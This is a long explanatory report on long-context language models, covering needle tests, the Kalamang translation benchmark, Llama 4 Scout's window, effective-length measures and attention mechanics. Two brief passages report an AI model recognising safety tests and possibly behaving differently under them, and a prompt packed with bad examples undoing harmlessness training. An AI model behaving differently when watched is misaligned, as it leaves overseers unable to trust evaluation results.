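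The task becomes much harder when the answer depends on several passages. Suppose a travel agent loads 500 pages of notes and asks what lunch by Dolores Park will cost for two adults and two children under ten. According to page 12, the deli on 18th Street is beside the park. The deli's price of $14 a sandwich is on page 40, and its half-price offer for children under ten is on page 310. The notes also contain last year's price of $12 and the prices at a dozen other places. The right answer is $42, for two sandwiches at $14 and two at $7. A search for "Dolores Park" leads to page 12, which has no price. A model that misses page 310 will answer $56, and one that uses last year's price will answer $36. Either model could score 100% on Kamradt's test.

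Anthropic's figures for its own models show the same gap between finding text and understanding it. Its Claude 3 model card includes results on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens, written so that people who only skim the story tend to get them wrong. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, scored higher than Claude 2.1 on the needle test (95.9% to 94.5%) but lower on QuALITY (80.2% to 85.5%).

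In March 2024 LangChain, a company that makes software for building applications on language models, extended Kamradt's code to several needles at once. *Multi Needle in a Haystack* (Gola, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 had to list one, three or ten "secret ingredients" of the perfect pizza hidden in inputs of 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. GPT-4 found a smaller share of the ingredients as their number rose and as the text grew longer. In one run with ten ingredients and only 24,800 tokens, it named just the last four in the text. With ten needles, GPT-4 began missing those near the start of the document at about 25,000 tokens, about a third of the 73,000 at which this happened in Kamradt's single-needle test.

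LangChain then added what Gola called an extremely simple form of reasoning, asking for the first letter of each ingredient instead of its name, and GPT-4 did worse again. The experiment was small, with three runs per setting, but it tested two of the steps missing from Kamradt's test.

### The pizza remark

Anthropic released the Claude 3 models on 4 March 2024. In its announcement, as reprinted by AIwire (2024), Anthropic described the largest model, Claude 3 Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It also reported that Opus scored above 99% on the needle-in-a-haystack test and had sometimes identified the limitations of the test itself.

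The company was referring to answers like one that Alex Albert, a prompt engineer at Anthropic, posted on X the same day. The needle was a sentence about an "International Pizza Connoisseurs Association" choosing figs, prosciutto and goat cheese as the most delicious pizza toppings. Opus quoted it correctly. It then wrote that the sentence was out of place among documents about programming languages, startups and finding work you love, and that someone might have put it there as a joke "or to test if I was paying attention".

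Albert wrote that Opus had recognised an artificial test of its attention, and called this "meta-awareness". The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell found it "fairly terrifying", according to Entrepreneur. VentureBeat reported that other engineers were impressed by what looked like metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Some coverage went further and treated a test of whether a model could find a sentence as evidence about its mind. Live Science's *Claude 3 Opus has stunned AI researchers with its intellect and 'self-awareness'* asked whether the model could think for itself, and a post on HackerNoon asked whether artificial general intelligence was getting closer.

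The other reading, suggested by VentureBeat, is that Opus might have learned about needle tests from its training data and matched them to the text in front of it, which would not require any awareness of what it was. Showmetech reported that Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, also attributed the remark to pattern-matching. The training data probably didn't include Kamradt's test, because Anthropic says the model's web data ends in August 2023, three months before Kamradt ran it, but people wrote about trick questions and attention checks long before that.

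The remark does show something beyond retrieval. Opus compared a sentence with the subject of the surrounding documents, saw that it didn't belong and offered a sensible explanation. A paragraph of output can't settle whether that involved awareness, and awareness isn't needed to explain it. The sensitivity to misplaced sentences wasn't new either. By Anthropic's account, Claude 2.1 had responded to the same oddity four months earlier by declining to answer, and it scored 27%. Opus answered first and commented afterwards, with help from the prompt, since its reply opens with the "most relevant sentence" phrase that Anthropic had built into the test. Observers took Claude 2.1's refusal as a failure of memory, but saw a hint of self-awareness in Opus's comment.

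The remark is weak evidence of general intelligence because it is a selected example. Anthropic wrote that such comments appeared "in certain instances" but gave no rate, and the comments don't show how Opus would handle an unfamiliar task. Albert drew the modest lesson that the industry needed more realistic tests, and Anthropic warned in the model card that the task's contrived nature could become a limitation.

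Later models made the practical problem more pressing. Nolan (2025) reported in *I think you're testing me* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when Anthropic's safety researchers were testing it. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently during the test, which makes the results harder to trust.

### Where the test stands now

Leading models exhausted the needle test within about eight months of its appearance. Google reported 99% for Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 99.7% that June, with no loss at 200,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* also gives the share of problems each model solved on an internal coding test, which involved fixing bugs or adding features in real open-source software:

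| Model | Needle test, all lengths | Needle test at 200,000 tokens | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.9% | 91.9% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.4% | 91.4% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.4% | 98.3% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 99.7% | 64% |

The needle-in-a-haystack score rose by 0.3 points between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the coding score rose by 26. All four models had the same 200,000-token window, so window size could not distinguish them.

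A near-perfect needle score does not show that a model performs equally well on every long-context task, though *Context Rot*, a study by the retrieval software company Chroma, noted that people often assume it does. Chroma tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks.

The test is still used as a quick check. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests associated with the UK government, includes a version that uses Kamradt's original 15-by-15 grid by default. EvalScope, another testing toolkit, has a version that stops at 32,000 tokens unless the user sets a higher limit. Dhinakaran and Jolley had already cut their running time from three days to two hours, and a low score is a useful warning of a problem with the model or the prompt. Developers who want to advertise long-context ability now use harder versions of the test. When Anthropic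 released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported 76% on a version with eight needles in a million tokens, against 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Elets News Network's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 with Improved Long-Context* (2026).

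## Gemini 1.5 Pro, one million tokens and the Kalamang grammar book

On 15 February 2024, three months after Claude 2.1 came out, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a context window of up to one million tokens, compared with 32,000 for Gemini 1.0. Most customers would start with 128,000, while a limited group of developers and businesses tried the full million. In *Our next-generation model*, Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called it the longest window of any large-scale foundation model and added that Google had tested up to 10 million tokens in research. They said a million tokens could hold an hour of video, 11 hours of audio or more than 700,000 words.

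Hassabis wrote that a bigger window makes a model's output "more consistent, relevant and useful". Gemini 1.5 Pro reasoned about details scattered through the 402-page transcript of the Apollo 11 mission, and identified a scene in a 44-minute Buster Keaton film from a simple line drawing. On the needle-in-a-haystack test, it found the hidden text 99% of the time in inputs of up to a million tokens. *Google unveils a more capable Gemini Pro AI* (Kahn, 2024), a launch-day report in *Fortune*, called the new model "more capable" and said it could process more data in one go than any other on the market.

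In Google's own tests of text, code, images, audio and video, Gemini 1.5 Pro performed at about the level of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the company's largest model, with a context window about 30 times as long. Matching Ultra with less computation was an achievement. But most standard tests use short inputs, so they could not show what the long window added, and the results gave no evidence that it had made the model generally smarter.

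*What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024), a follow-up post on Google's blog, quotes Nikolay Savinov, one of the project's leaders, as saying that the original plan was 128,000 tokens and that he suggested a million because "setting an ambitious bar would be good". Another researcher, Machel Reid, recalled wondering at first what anyone would use a million tokens for. Reid's favourite use involved a language called Kalamang.

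### One book, one language

Kalamang is a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, most of them on the Karas Islands in eastern Indonesia. It has almost no presence online, but the linguist Eline Visser has written a grammar of about 500 pages. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer, Visser and three colleagues turned the book into a benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book. According to *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on compact ways to store long documents for language models, the benchmark supplies the grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences. The model has to translate short sentences between the two languages.

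This was a much better test of learning than hiding a sentence in some essays, because a model that knows no Kalamang has to get any skill it shows from the prompt. The models that Tanzer's team tested could not take in the whole book, so the team gave them selected parts. Gemini 1.5 Pro had room for all 500 pages, which by Epoch AI's rules of thumb come to between 167,000 and 333,000 tokens, well under half the window.

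Pichai and Hassabis reported that, given the grammar manual, the model learned to translate English into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, gave chrF scores of 58.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 57.0 for the person and 45.8 for the best earlier model. chrF scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters it shares with a reference translation.

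The person was one linguist who did not speak Kalamang and worked from the same materials. Matching that linguist after a few minutes with the book is impressive for a machine, but it is far from matching a speaker. Google's sentence also covers only translation from English into Kalamang. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, looked back at both the original study and Google's and concluded that the models did respectably but did not match the human.

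### "A step up in intelligence"

In March 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the AI researchers Sholto Douglas, who had worked on Gemini, and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic. In the published interview, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, Patel suggested that long context was underrated. Douglas agreed, and said that before working on it he hadn't appreciated "how much of a step up in intelligence it was" for a model to have its onboarding problem solved almost instantly. A new employee may need months to learn a company's code and habits, while a model with a million-token window can have all of the code in its context from the first question.

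Douglas's main evidence was about next-token prediction and came from graphs of perplexity in Google's technical report. Perplexity is derived from the loss, and a perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Perplexity fell as researchers gave the model more of a code base, and Douglas said people normally associate that kind of improvement with a huge increase in model size.

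The comparison draws on the scaling laws, under which bigger models have lower loss, and lower loss had come with new abilities. But a bigger model predicts almost any text better, while a model that has just read a code base gets better at predicting *that code base*, partly because names, comments and habits of style repeat from file to file. Some of the gain may well come from understanding how the program works, and a developer would value it either way, but it is weak evidence about how the model would do on an unrelated problem.

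Douglas then said that the model had outdone a human expert who had a couple of months to learn Kalamang. Google's announcement had claimed that the model performed at a similar level to a person, and the only advantage Dean had reported was 1.3 points on an automatic score. Patel suggested that if Douglas's claim was true, the models were already superhuman in an important sense, since no person can hold a million tokens in mind while solving a problem. Douglas generally agreed, because a model could now have information its user did not.

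Patel asked how in-context learning works, and Douglas compared it to training. Developers train a model by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments to its weights, each of which reduces its errors a little. Douglas cited research in which a model's processing of examples in the prompt had much the same effect as a few of these steps, with each layer of the model doing roughly the work of one. Bricken described the experiment: researchers put examples of a simple line-fitting problem in the prompt, and the model's error fell as the number of examples rose. (Bricken also pointed out an unwelcome consequence. If a prompt can train a model, a user might fill one with bad examples and undo the training that made the model harmless.)

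If the comparison holds in general, a longer window amounts to a longer training run, which would make window size much more interesting than a measure of capacity alone. But fitting a line to points is a very simple problem, and a model that can do it from examples may not be able to learn a language from a description, so that ability had to be tested separately.

Douglas was more careful later in the same interview. Patel suggested that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, had not taken off because models could not stay engaged with a task for hours or weeks, and asked whether longer windows would help. Douglas said the problem was instead "nines of reliability", meaning the difference between getting a step right 90%, 99% or 99.9% of the time. An agent with a 90% chance of success at each step completes ten steps in a row only about 35% of the time. At 99% it completes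 them about 90% of the time, and at 99.9% about 99%. Douglas said an agent needs some context to fit a long task in, but context had not been the limiting factor so far.

On reasoning, Douglas compared models and people to planes and birds, which fly in different ways. Douglas thought a long context might give a model a working memory that people can't have, but might not be "the key thing towards actual reasoning". Douglas did think context mattered to the jump between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when models began adapting to examples in the prompt, and doubted that this would have happened with a tiny window. Although Douglas had called long context a step up in intelligence, he regarded it as one ingredient, and not the one holding models back. When Douglas and Bricken returned to the podcast in May 2025, Patel recalled the reliability claim and wondered whether it still explained why coding agents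 couldn't do a full day's work.

### Taking the book apart

Visser's grammar book explains how Kalamang works and gives more than 1,000 example sentences with translations, which take up less than a fifth of the text. Google had given Gemini the book along with further sentence pairs, so it was impossible to tell from its score whether the model had used the explanations, the examples or the extra pairs. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) sorted the book by hand into examples and explanations. They then asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model in the same family with the same million-token window, to translate with one, the other, both or neither.

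They scored the translations with chrF++, a variant of chrF that also takes some account of word order. Suppose the reference translation is *bal se sorat koraru*, "the dog has bitten the fish", and the model writes *bal sorat koraru*, leaving out the little word that marks the action as already done. The calculation for single words goes like this:

1. Precision, P, is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference: 3 out of 3, or 1.
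2. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that the model produced: 3 out of 4, or 0.75.
3. The formula 5PR / (4P + R) combines them, giving recall more weight. Here it comes to 0.79.

The model does worse on pairs of neighbouring words. Only one of its two pairs is among the three in the reference, so P is 0.5, R is 0.33 and the result is 0.36. The full score is the average of such results for single words, word pairs and runs of one to six characters, on a scale from 0 to 100. A good translation in different words can therefore score badly, and a wrong one can gain points by sharing a lot of spelling with the reference.

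Aycock and colleagues measured length with a tool that splits text roughly into words. The whole book is 99,600 words by that count, and more than 200,000 of the tokens a model reads. The "vocabulary" column gives the share of distinct Kalamang words in the test answers that also appeared in the prompt.

| What Gemini 1.5 Flash had in its prompt | Length | Vocabulary | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
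|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 0% | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 45.7% | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's example sentences | 18,300 | 41.4% | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 35.0% | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 54.3% | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples as a plain list of sentence pairs | 15,600 | 46.3% | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| The same list with word-by-word analysis | 22,700 | 39.3% | 33.7 | 32.8 |
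| Five retrieved examples per word | 850 | 46.3% | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations make up about four-fifths of the book, but on their own they did much worse than the examples in both directions. They still scored 22.6, compared with 11.0 for no help at all. Over a third of the vocabulary in the answers appears in the explanations, and across all the prompts Aycock and colleagues tested, scores rose closely with vocabulary (a correlation of 0.92 into Kalamang). They concluded that the explanations had helped by supplying words rather than by teaching grammar.

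For translation into Kalamang, the best of these prompts was one of the shortest. For each word in the sentence to be translated, a program looked up the five example sentences with the closest match and put only those in the prompt, about 850 words in all. This prompt scored 38.9, against 34.4 for one more than 100 times as long. The comparison with the plain list is more informative, because the program drew its examples from that list and the two prompts covered the same 46.3% of the vocabulary. Flash scored 12 points lower with the full list, where it had to find the useful sentences among about 1,200. Finding them was evidently part of the difficulty, even though the list would fill only a few per cent of a million-token window. For translation from Kalamang, the selected examples and the full list scored the same.

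These figures include one hint that the model did learn some grammar. Linguists often print a word-by-word analysis, called a gloss, under an example sentence, with labels such as "object" beside the parts of words that have a grammatical function. Adding the glosses to the plain list raised the score for translation into Kalamang by seven points. Clearer layout may explain part of the gain, but the labels are grammatical information. Aycock and colleagues' evidence is strongest against the usefulness of prose explanations.

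They also tested whether the model needed a long prompt at all. They took a specialist translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, small by 2024 standards, and trained it further on the book's example sentences, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, about the same as Flash with the whole book, but was well behind Flash translating from Kalamang (28.6 to 34.4).

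Google's claim still holds if read literally. Flash scored 11.0 with no help and 34.4 with the book, so it picked up a good deal of Kalamang from its prompt. The rise is hard to explain by memorisation, because although the test sentences have been online since 2020, a model that remembered them would have done better with no help. But the finding undermines the idea that the model studied a grammar and worked out the language from its rules, since nearly everything it gained could have come from matching words and imitating similar sentences. Brown and colleagues had already shown that sort of in-context learning in GPT-3, which had a 2,048-token window.

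Aycock and colleagues left open the possibility that models can use books, and even grammar. In two other tests, Flash had to tell a genuine Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one and supply the glosses for a sentence. It did best on both when the prompt combined the examples with a list of Kalamang's grammatical features from a linguistic database, although its lead in the gloss test was slight (46.1% of word parts correct, against 45.4% with the examples alone).

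Their study also has limits. They tested Flash, a weaker model than the 1.5 Pro that Google had tested, because running Pro would have been too expensive. They had only 100 Kalamang test sentences, most of them short and easy. But when they repeated the experiment in Nepali and Guarani, with 1,012 sentences each, the full grammar book was again no better than its examples alone, or only marginally better. In Guarani, translations were worse with the book than with no help at all.

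They scored the translations automatically because they could not find proficient Kalamang speakers to judge them. Small differences on this kind of scale mean little. According to research they cite, two systems must differ by about three points on ordinary chrF before 90% of people agree that one is better, and Gemini's original lead over the linguist was 1.3 points. They also checked a few translations into English by eye. For a sentence meaning "He has a kidney disease", Flash wrote "He is sick" when given only the example sentences and "He/She is not sick" when given the whole book.

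### Newer models and other languages

Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, repeated Google's experiment and got the same result, a chrF of 59.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which also has a million-token window, scored 56.6. They then varied what GPT-4.1 had in its prompt. It scored 17.4 with no help, 44.7 with the grammar only, 56.7 with sentence pairs only and 58.2 with both. The last two are about half a standard deviation apart, so there is no clear sign that adding the grammar helped. These scores can't be compared directly with those for Flash, because they use a different scale, but the order is the same. Shaw and colleagues also describe a 2024 study in which Jonathan Hus and Antonios Anastasopoulos tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages. In all but three cases the model did better with a dictionary and the book's sentences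 than when it was also given the full book.

The main part of their study dealt with Kanuri, which about 9.7 million people speak in and around north-eastern Nigeria. Unlike Kalamang, it has enough speakers to judge translations. GPT-4.1 translated from English into Kanuri using a dictionary and either a full grammar of more than 300,000 tokens or only the sentence pairs from it. A linguist who knew practically no Kanuri also translated, using the grammar and dictionary. Native speakers then compared each translation with one by another native speaker, without knowing which was which, and said which sounded more natural. To check the meaning, native speakers translated the results back into English, and an English speaker compared them with the original. On the scale below, 100 means that the judges could not tell the translation from a native speaker's.

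| Translator | Naturalness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the full grammar | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4.1 with sentence pairs only | 15.4 | 28.8 |
| Linguist with the grammar | 11.5 | 26.9 |

The differences between the rows are too small to rank the three with confidence, and all three are very far from 100. GPT-4.1 again matched a person learning from the same content, and the result was mostly poor Kanuri. One English sentence advised staying away from anyone shouting in a public place. The machine translation instead advised keeping informed whoever is always investigating where meetings are held.

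Stronger models can follow grammatical rules, at least in controlled conditions. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) used cryptographic methods to make artificial languages from Latin and French, then asked models to translate them using explanations from a grammar. The models showed a measurable ability to learn from the explanations, but this ability shrank as the grammar became more complicated.

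Petty and colleagues invented languages, including their vocabulary, so no model could have seen them in training. Each grammar was a list of 25 to nearly 10,000 exact rules, and the prompts contained no example translations. GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. They present this as evidence against the conclusion that models need example sentences, and it is good evidence that a 2025 model can translate by rule. But even with every rule in the prompt, accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules a human language would need, and noticeably for sentences of more than 20 words. The most common mistakes included choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary and leaving words untranslated. Real grammars are vaguer than these, so Petty and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how well models can apply a grammar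 from the prompt. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and its successors may do better with large grammars.

How well a model uses reference material depends on its training as well as the size of its window. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, for good translations from other little-documented languages, always with a dictionary, example sentences and passages of grammar in the prompt. They kept Kalamang out of the training. With the same materials in the prompt, the training raised the model's score for English into Kalamang from 25.6 to 34.6. When they repeated the training and testing with one of the materials missing, the score fell by only 1.5 points without the grammar passages, compared with 7.3 without the example sentences and 8.4 without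 the dictionary.

The best prompts so far had been short, which leaves open whether a very large number of examples would work better. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Javanese and Sundanese, two Indonesian languages, with prompts ranging from 128 tokens to about a million. The two models tested had 7 and 8 billion parameters, and both had million-token windows. Translation improved at first, but most of the gain came within the first 16,000 to 66,000 tokens. Quality fell once the prompt filled more than about half of the window, and in some runs one of the models did worse with a nearly full window than with no examples.

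## Llama 4 Scout's ten million tokens and the gap between nominal and effective length

In April 2025, nearly fourteen months after Google announced a million-token window, Meta announced a ten-million-token window for Llama 4 Scout, the smaller of two models it released for anyone to download. The larger, Llama 4 Maverick, had a million-token window, and its headline number was a leaderboard score earned by an experimental version. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave Llama 3's window as 128,000 tokens and said the increase would allow summaries of many documents at once and "reasoning over vast codebases". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the new length "nearly infinite", according to R&D World, which put it at roughly 15,000 pages. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, wrote more carefully of a "claimed" 10 million tokens.

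### What Meta measured

Meta trained Scout with a context length of 256,000 tokens, both in pretraining and in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The advertised window is about 39 times as long. Meta also did long-context training on specialised data during "mid-training", between those two stages, but gave no length for it. The company expected Scout to apply what it had learned to much longer inputs, an ability researchers call length generalisation.

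Meta offered two results as evidence for Llama 4 Scout's 10-million-token context window: a needle-in-a-haystack test and the model's cumulative negative log-likelihood, or total prediction loss, over 10 million tokens of code. Neither tests reasoning over a codebase. If the total loss rises steadily instead of shooting up, the model has not broken down at great length. Douglas had cited the same kind of evidence for Gemini, and it has the same weakness. A model can predict most tokens in a program from the few hundred before them, so the loss could rise steadily even if the model made no use of anything nine million tokens back.

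Meta also ran Google's Kalamang test. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of public material on the models with almost the same title as Meta's post, reprints the scores. Scout's chrF for English into Kalamang was 42.2 with half of the grammar book in its prompt and 39.7 with all of it. Maverick's fell from 54.0 to 50.8. For translation out of Kalamang, the second half of the book made almost no difference to either model. The drops are about the smallest that people notice in a translation, so they don't prove that the extra text did harm, but it clearly didn't help. The whole book fills only two or three per cent of Scout's window.

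Users complained within days. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, mentions early users on Reddit who found that Scout's answers got worse from about 32,000 tokens. These reports are anecdotal, and a faulty installation can cause the same problem, so the question needs proper measurement.

### Effective length as a formula

Let A(L) be a model's accuracy on some task when the input is L tokens long, and let p be the accuracy that the user requires. The effective length is then:

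L_eff(p) = the largest L for which A(ℓ) ≥ p at every length ℓ up to L

A model's effective length is the length up to which it stays reliable at every shorter length too, even if its accuracy dips and later recovers. A model that is reliable at 10,000 and 50,000 tokens but not at 30,000 therefore has an effective length below 30,000.

A model's effective length depends on the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that accepts 128,000 tokens and can retrieve one fact at that length, but has a much shorter effective length for a code change that depends on several files. It advises companies to set their limit at the shortest effective length among the tasks that must remain reliable.

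### Epoch AI's figures

Epoch AI applied an 80% threshold to two benchmarks and published the results for several dozen models released up to June 2025. These are some of them:

| Model | Release | Advertised window (tokens) | Effective length at 80% (tokens) | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | September 2024 | 1,000,000 | 76 | 0.008% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,855 | 0.3% |
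| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 128,000 | 687 | 0.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 876,930 | 88% |

Scout has the largest window in the table and the second-shortest effective length. OpenAI's o3 has a window one-fiftieth the size and an effective length about 270 times as long. Scout also did slightly worse than Llama 3.3, an earlier Meta model with an ordinary-sized window, and about the same as Maverick (474 tokens), whose window is a tenth as long. Window size would have been almost no help in predicting how these models did on the two benchmarks.

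Epoch AI also estimated that the longest windows had grown by about 30 times a year since mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 10 to 50. The input length at which the top models reach 80% had risen by more than 250 times in nine months. That trend projects to 3,000 times over a full year, but the interval runs from 200 to 20,000 because the data cover less than a year and only a few models had reached six-figure lengths. Epoch AI concluded that the ability to use long inputs was probably growing faster than the windows themselves.

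Much of that improvement came without larger context windows. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted half as many tokens as Gemini 1.5 Pro but, on these figures, could use about 128 times as many. The gap remains for some kinds of work, though. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, the accuracy of leading models still dropped quickly as the material grew.

### How far to trust them

A figure of 464 tokens, or about 350 words, sounds absurd for a model that people use to summarise reports. It makes more sense in light of how Epoch AI calculates it:

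1. Take a model's scores at several input lengths on Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of stories, and on a version of MRCR, in which the model must retrieve one passage from a long conversation that also contains one similar passage.
2. For each benchmark, fit a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length.
3. Find the length at which the line crosses 80%, and discard the model if the answer is under 50 tokens.
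4. Average the two lengths. If the model has a score on only one benchmark, estimate the other from how the two benchmarks relate across models.

Suppose a model scores 90% at 1,000 tokens and 70% at 100,000. It loses 10 points for each tenfold increase in length, so its line crosses 80% at 10,000 tokens. If the other benchmark gives 30,000, the published figure is the average, 20,000.

Scout's 464 therefore means that its fitted line fell to 80% at a length shorter than almost any realistic input. The measure cannot distinguish a model that gets worse as texts get longer from one that is mediocre at the task at every length. Aycock and colleagues got real gains from Gemini 1.5 Flash with a prompt of more than 200,000 tokens, so its figure of 76 can't mean that it ignores everything after the first few lines.

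At the other end of the scale, small differences in accuracy produce large differences in estimated length. If a model scores 90% at 10,000 tokens and 85% at 100,000, its line reaches 80% at a million tokens. If it scored 83% at 100,000 instead, the line would reach 80% at about 268,000. Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens, and Epoch AI warns that its estimates for the few models still above 80% there are less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 876,930 is one of these extrapolated estimates.

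The estimates for missing scores are also rough. Thirty models had scores on both benchmarks and 26 had a score on only one, and the relationship Epoch AI used to fill the gaps explains only 37% of the variation.

All this shows up in the figures for successive releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the same million-token window throughout:

| Release of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Date | Effective length at 80% (tokens) |
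|---|---|---|
| Experimental (03-25) | 25 March 2025 | 122,505 |
| Preview (03-25) | 9 April 2025 | 13,643 |
| Preview (05-06) | 6 May 2025 | 25,747 |
| Preview (06-05) | 5 June 2025 | 876,930 |

The figure rose 64-fold in the two months from April to June. Google may well have improved the model, but the top two rows have the same version number and differ ninefold, which is noise if they are the same model. It is safest to read these results as orders of magnitude. On these tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro could use tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Scout couldn't use thousands.

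Scores also depend on a model's settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2,341 tokens in its ordinary mode and 11,250 with reasoning switched on, which lets the model write out its working before it answers. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 2,611 to 13,533, and one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 18,442 to 141,892. Each model's window was the same in both modes, so a buyer comparing windows would not see the difference.

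The choice of task can affect effective length more than anything else. Epoch AI used the easiest version of MRCR, which has one similar passage as a distractor. On the hardest version, which has seven, even the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only on inputs of 8,000 tokens. Its effective length is therefore either 8,000 tokens or more than 800,000, depending mainly on the number of distractors.

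Three versions of Qwen3, a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba, behave in the same way. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested them on tracking a variable through six changes scattered over a text, with 30 trials at each length. The accuracy of the version with 8 billion parameters had declined by the time the text reached 16,000 tokens, while the versions with 14 and 32 billion were still correct at 28,000, the longest input in the test. On Epoch AI's measure, the 8- and 14-billion versions are about equal, at 689 and 681 tokens, and only the largest stands out, at 6,366. The two tests therefore give different lengths and different rankings. They also used different thresholds and settings, which is another reason to name the task alongside any figure for effective length.

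### Diluted attention

A model can accept far more than it can use for several reasons, and the most basic lies in how it selects information. To produce the next token, the model gives every earlier token a relevance score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the model blends information from the tokens in proportion to them. With scores z₁ to zₙ, the weight on token i is:

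weight on token i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

The weights always add up to one, so each extra token takes a share from the others, however irrelevant it is. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, calls this "attention fading" and illustrates it with a text in which one token scores +3 and all the others −2. The formula gives these weights:

| Tokens in the input | Weight on the relevant token |
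|---|---|
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0015% |

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) calculate in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that a model has to score one token among N about ln N higher than the rest to keep half of the attention weight on it. The required lead is 6.9 for a thousand tokens, 13.8 for a million and 16.1 for ten million. In Nakanishi's example the lead is 5.

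Mohsin and colleagues conclude that a shortfall in effective length is a "mathematical necessity", which is somewhat stronger than their proof supports. The proof shows that the attention weight on the target shrinks toward zero as the input grows if the target's lead in score stays fixed. But a model can learn to give larger leads, and the lead needed grows by only 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length. Near-perfect needle scores at 200,000 tokens suggest that models manage this when the target stands out. It is harder when other passages also deserve a high score, because a distractor that scores as high as the right answer takes as much weight, and long inputs tend to contain more distractors.

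Engineers can also change the formula. Nakanishi multiplies the scores by a quantity that grows with the logarithm of the input length, which in the example keeps the weight on the relevant token close to 100% at any length. With this change, a small test model trained on 1,024-token sequences retrieved information reasonably accurately at up to ten times that length. Meta made a similar adjustment in Scout, sharpening the attention weights when the model runs.

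### Positions the model never saw

Attention by itself doesn't account for word order, so a model needs some way to mark each token's position. Most open models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which work as if each token carried a set of clock hands. Each hand turns by a fixed angle with every step through the text, some faster than others, and the model can use the angles between two tokens' hands to determine how far apart the tokens are.

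Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, give the number of tokens that hand d needs for a full turn:

λ_d = 2π × 10,000^(2d/D)

D is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation, and d runs from 1 to D/2. The fastest hand completes a turn every six or seven tokens, and the slowest about every 62,800.

When a model trains on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, RoPE's slowest hand never turns more than 23 degrees. If a user then gives the model 131,072 tokens, that hand goes round more than twice, and nearly all of the angles it passes through did not occur in training. Without an adjustment, RoPE models fail on texts longer than those they trained on.

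The simplest remedy is position interpolation, which *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (2024) describes as dividing the speed of every clock hand by s, the new window length over the old one. In the example s is 32, and the slowest hand again stops at 23 degrees. But the fastest hand now takes 200 tokens or more to go round, so neighbouring tokens look almost alike, and the model can't follow a sentence if it can't tell them apart. Peng and colleagues report that earlier attempts with this method reached only about s = 8 before the output began to degrade, even after further training.

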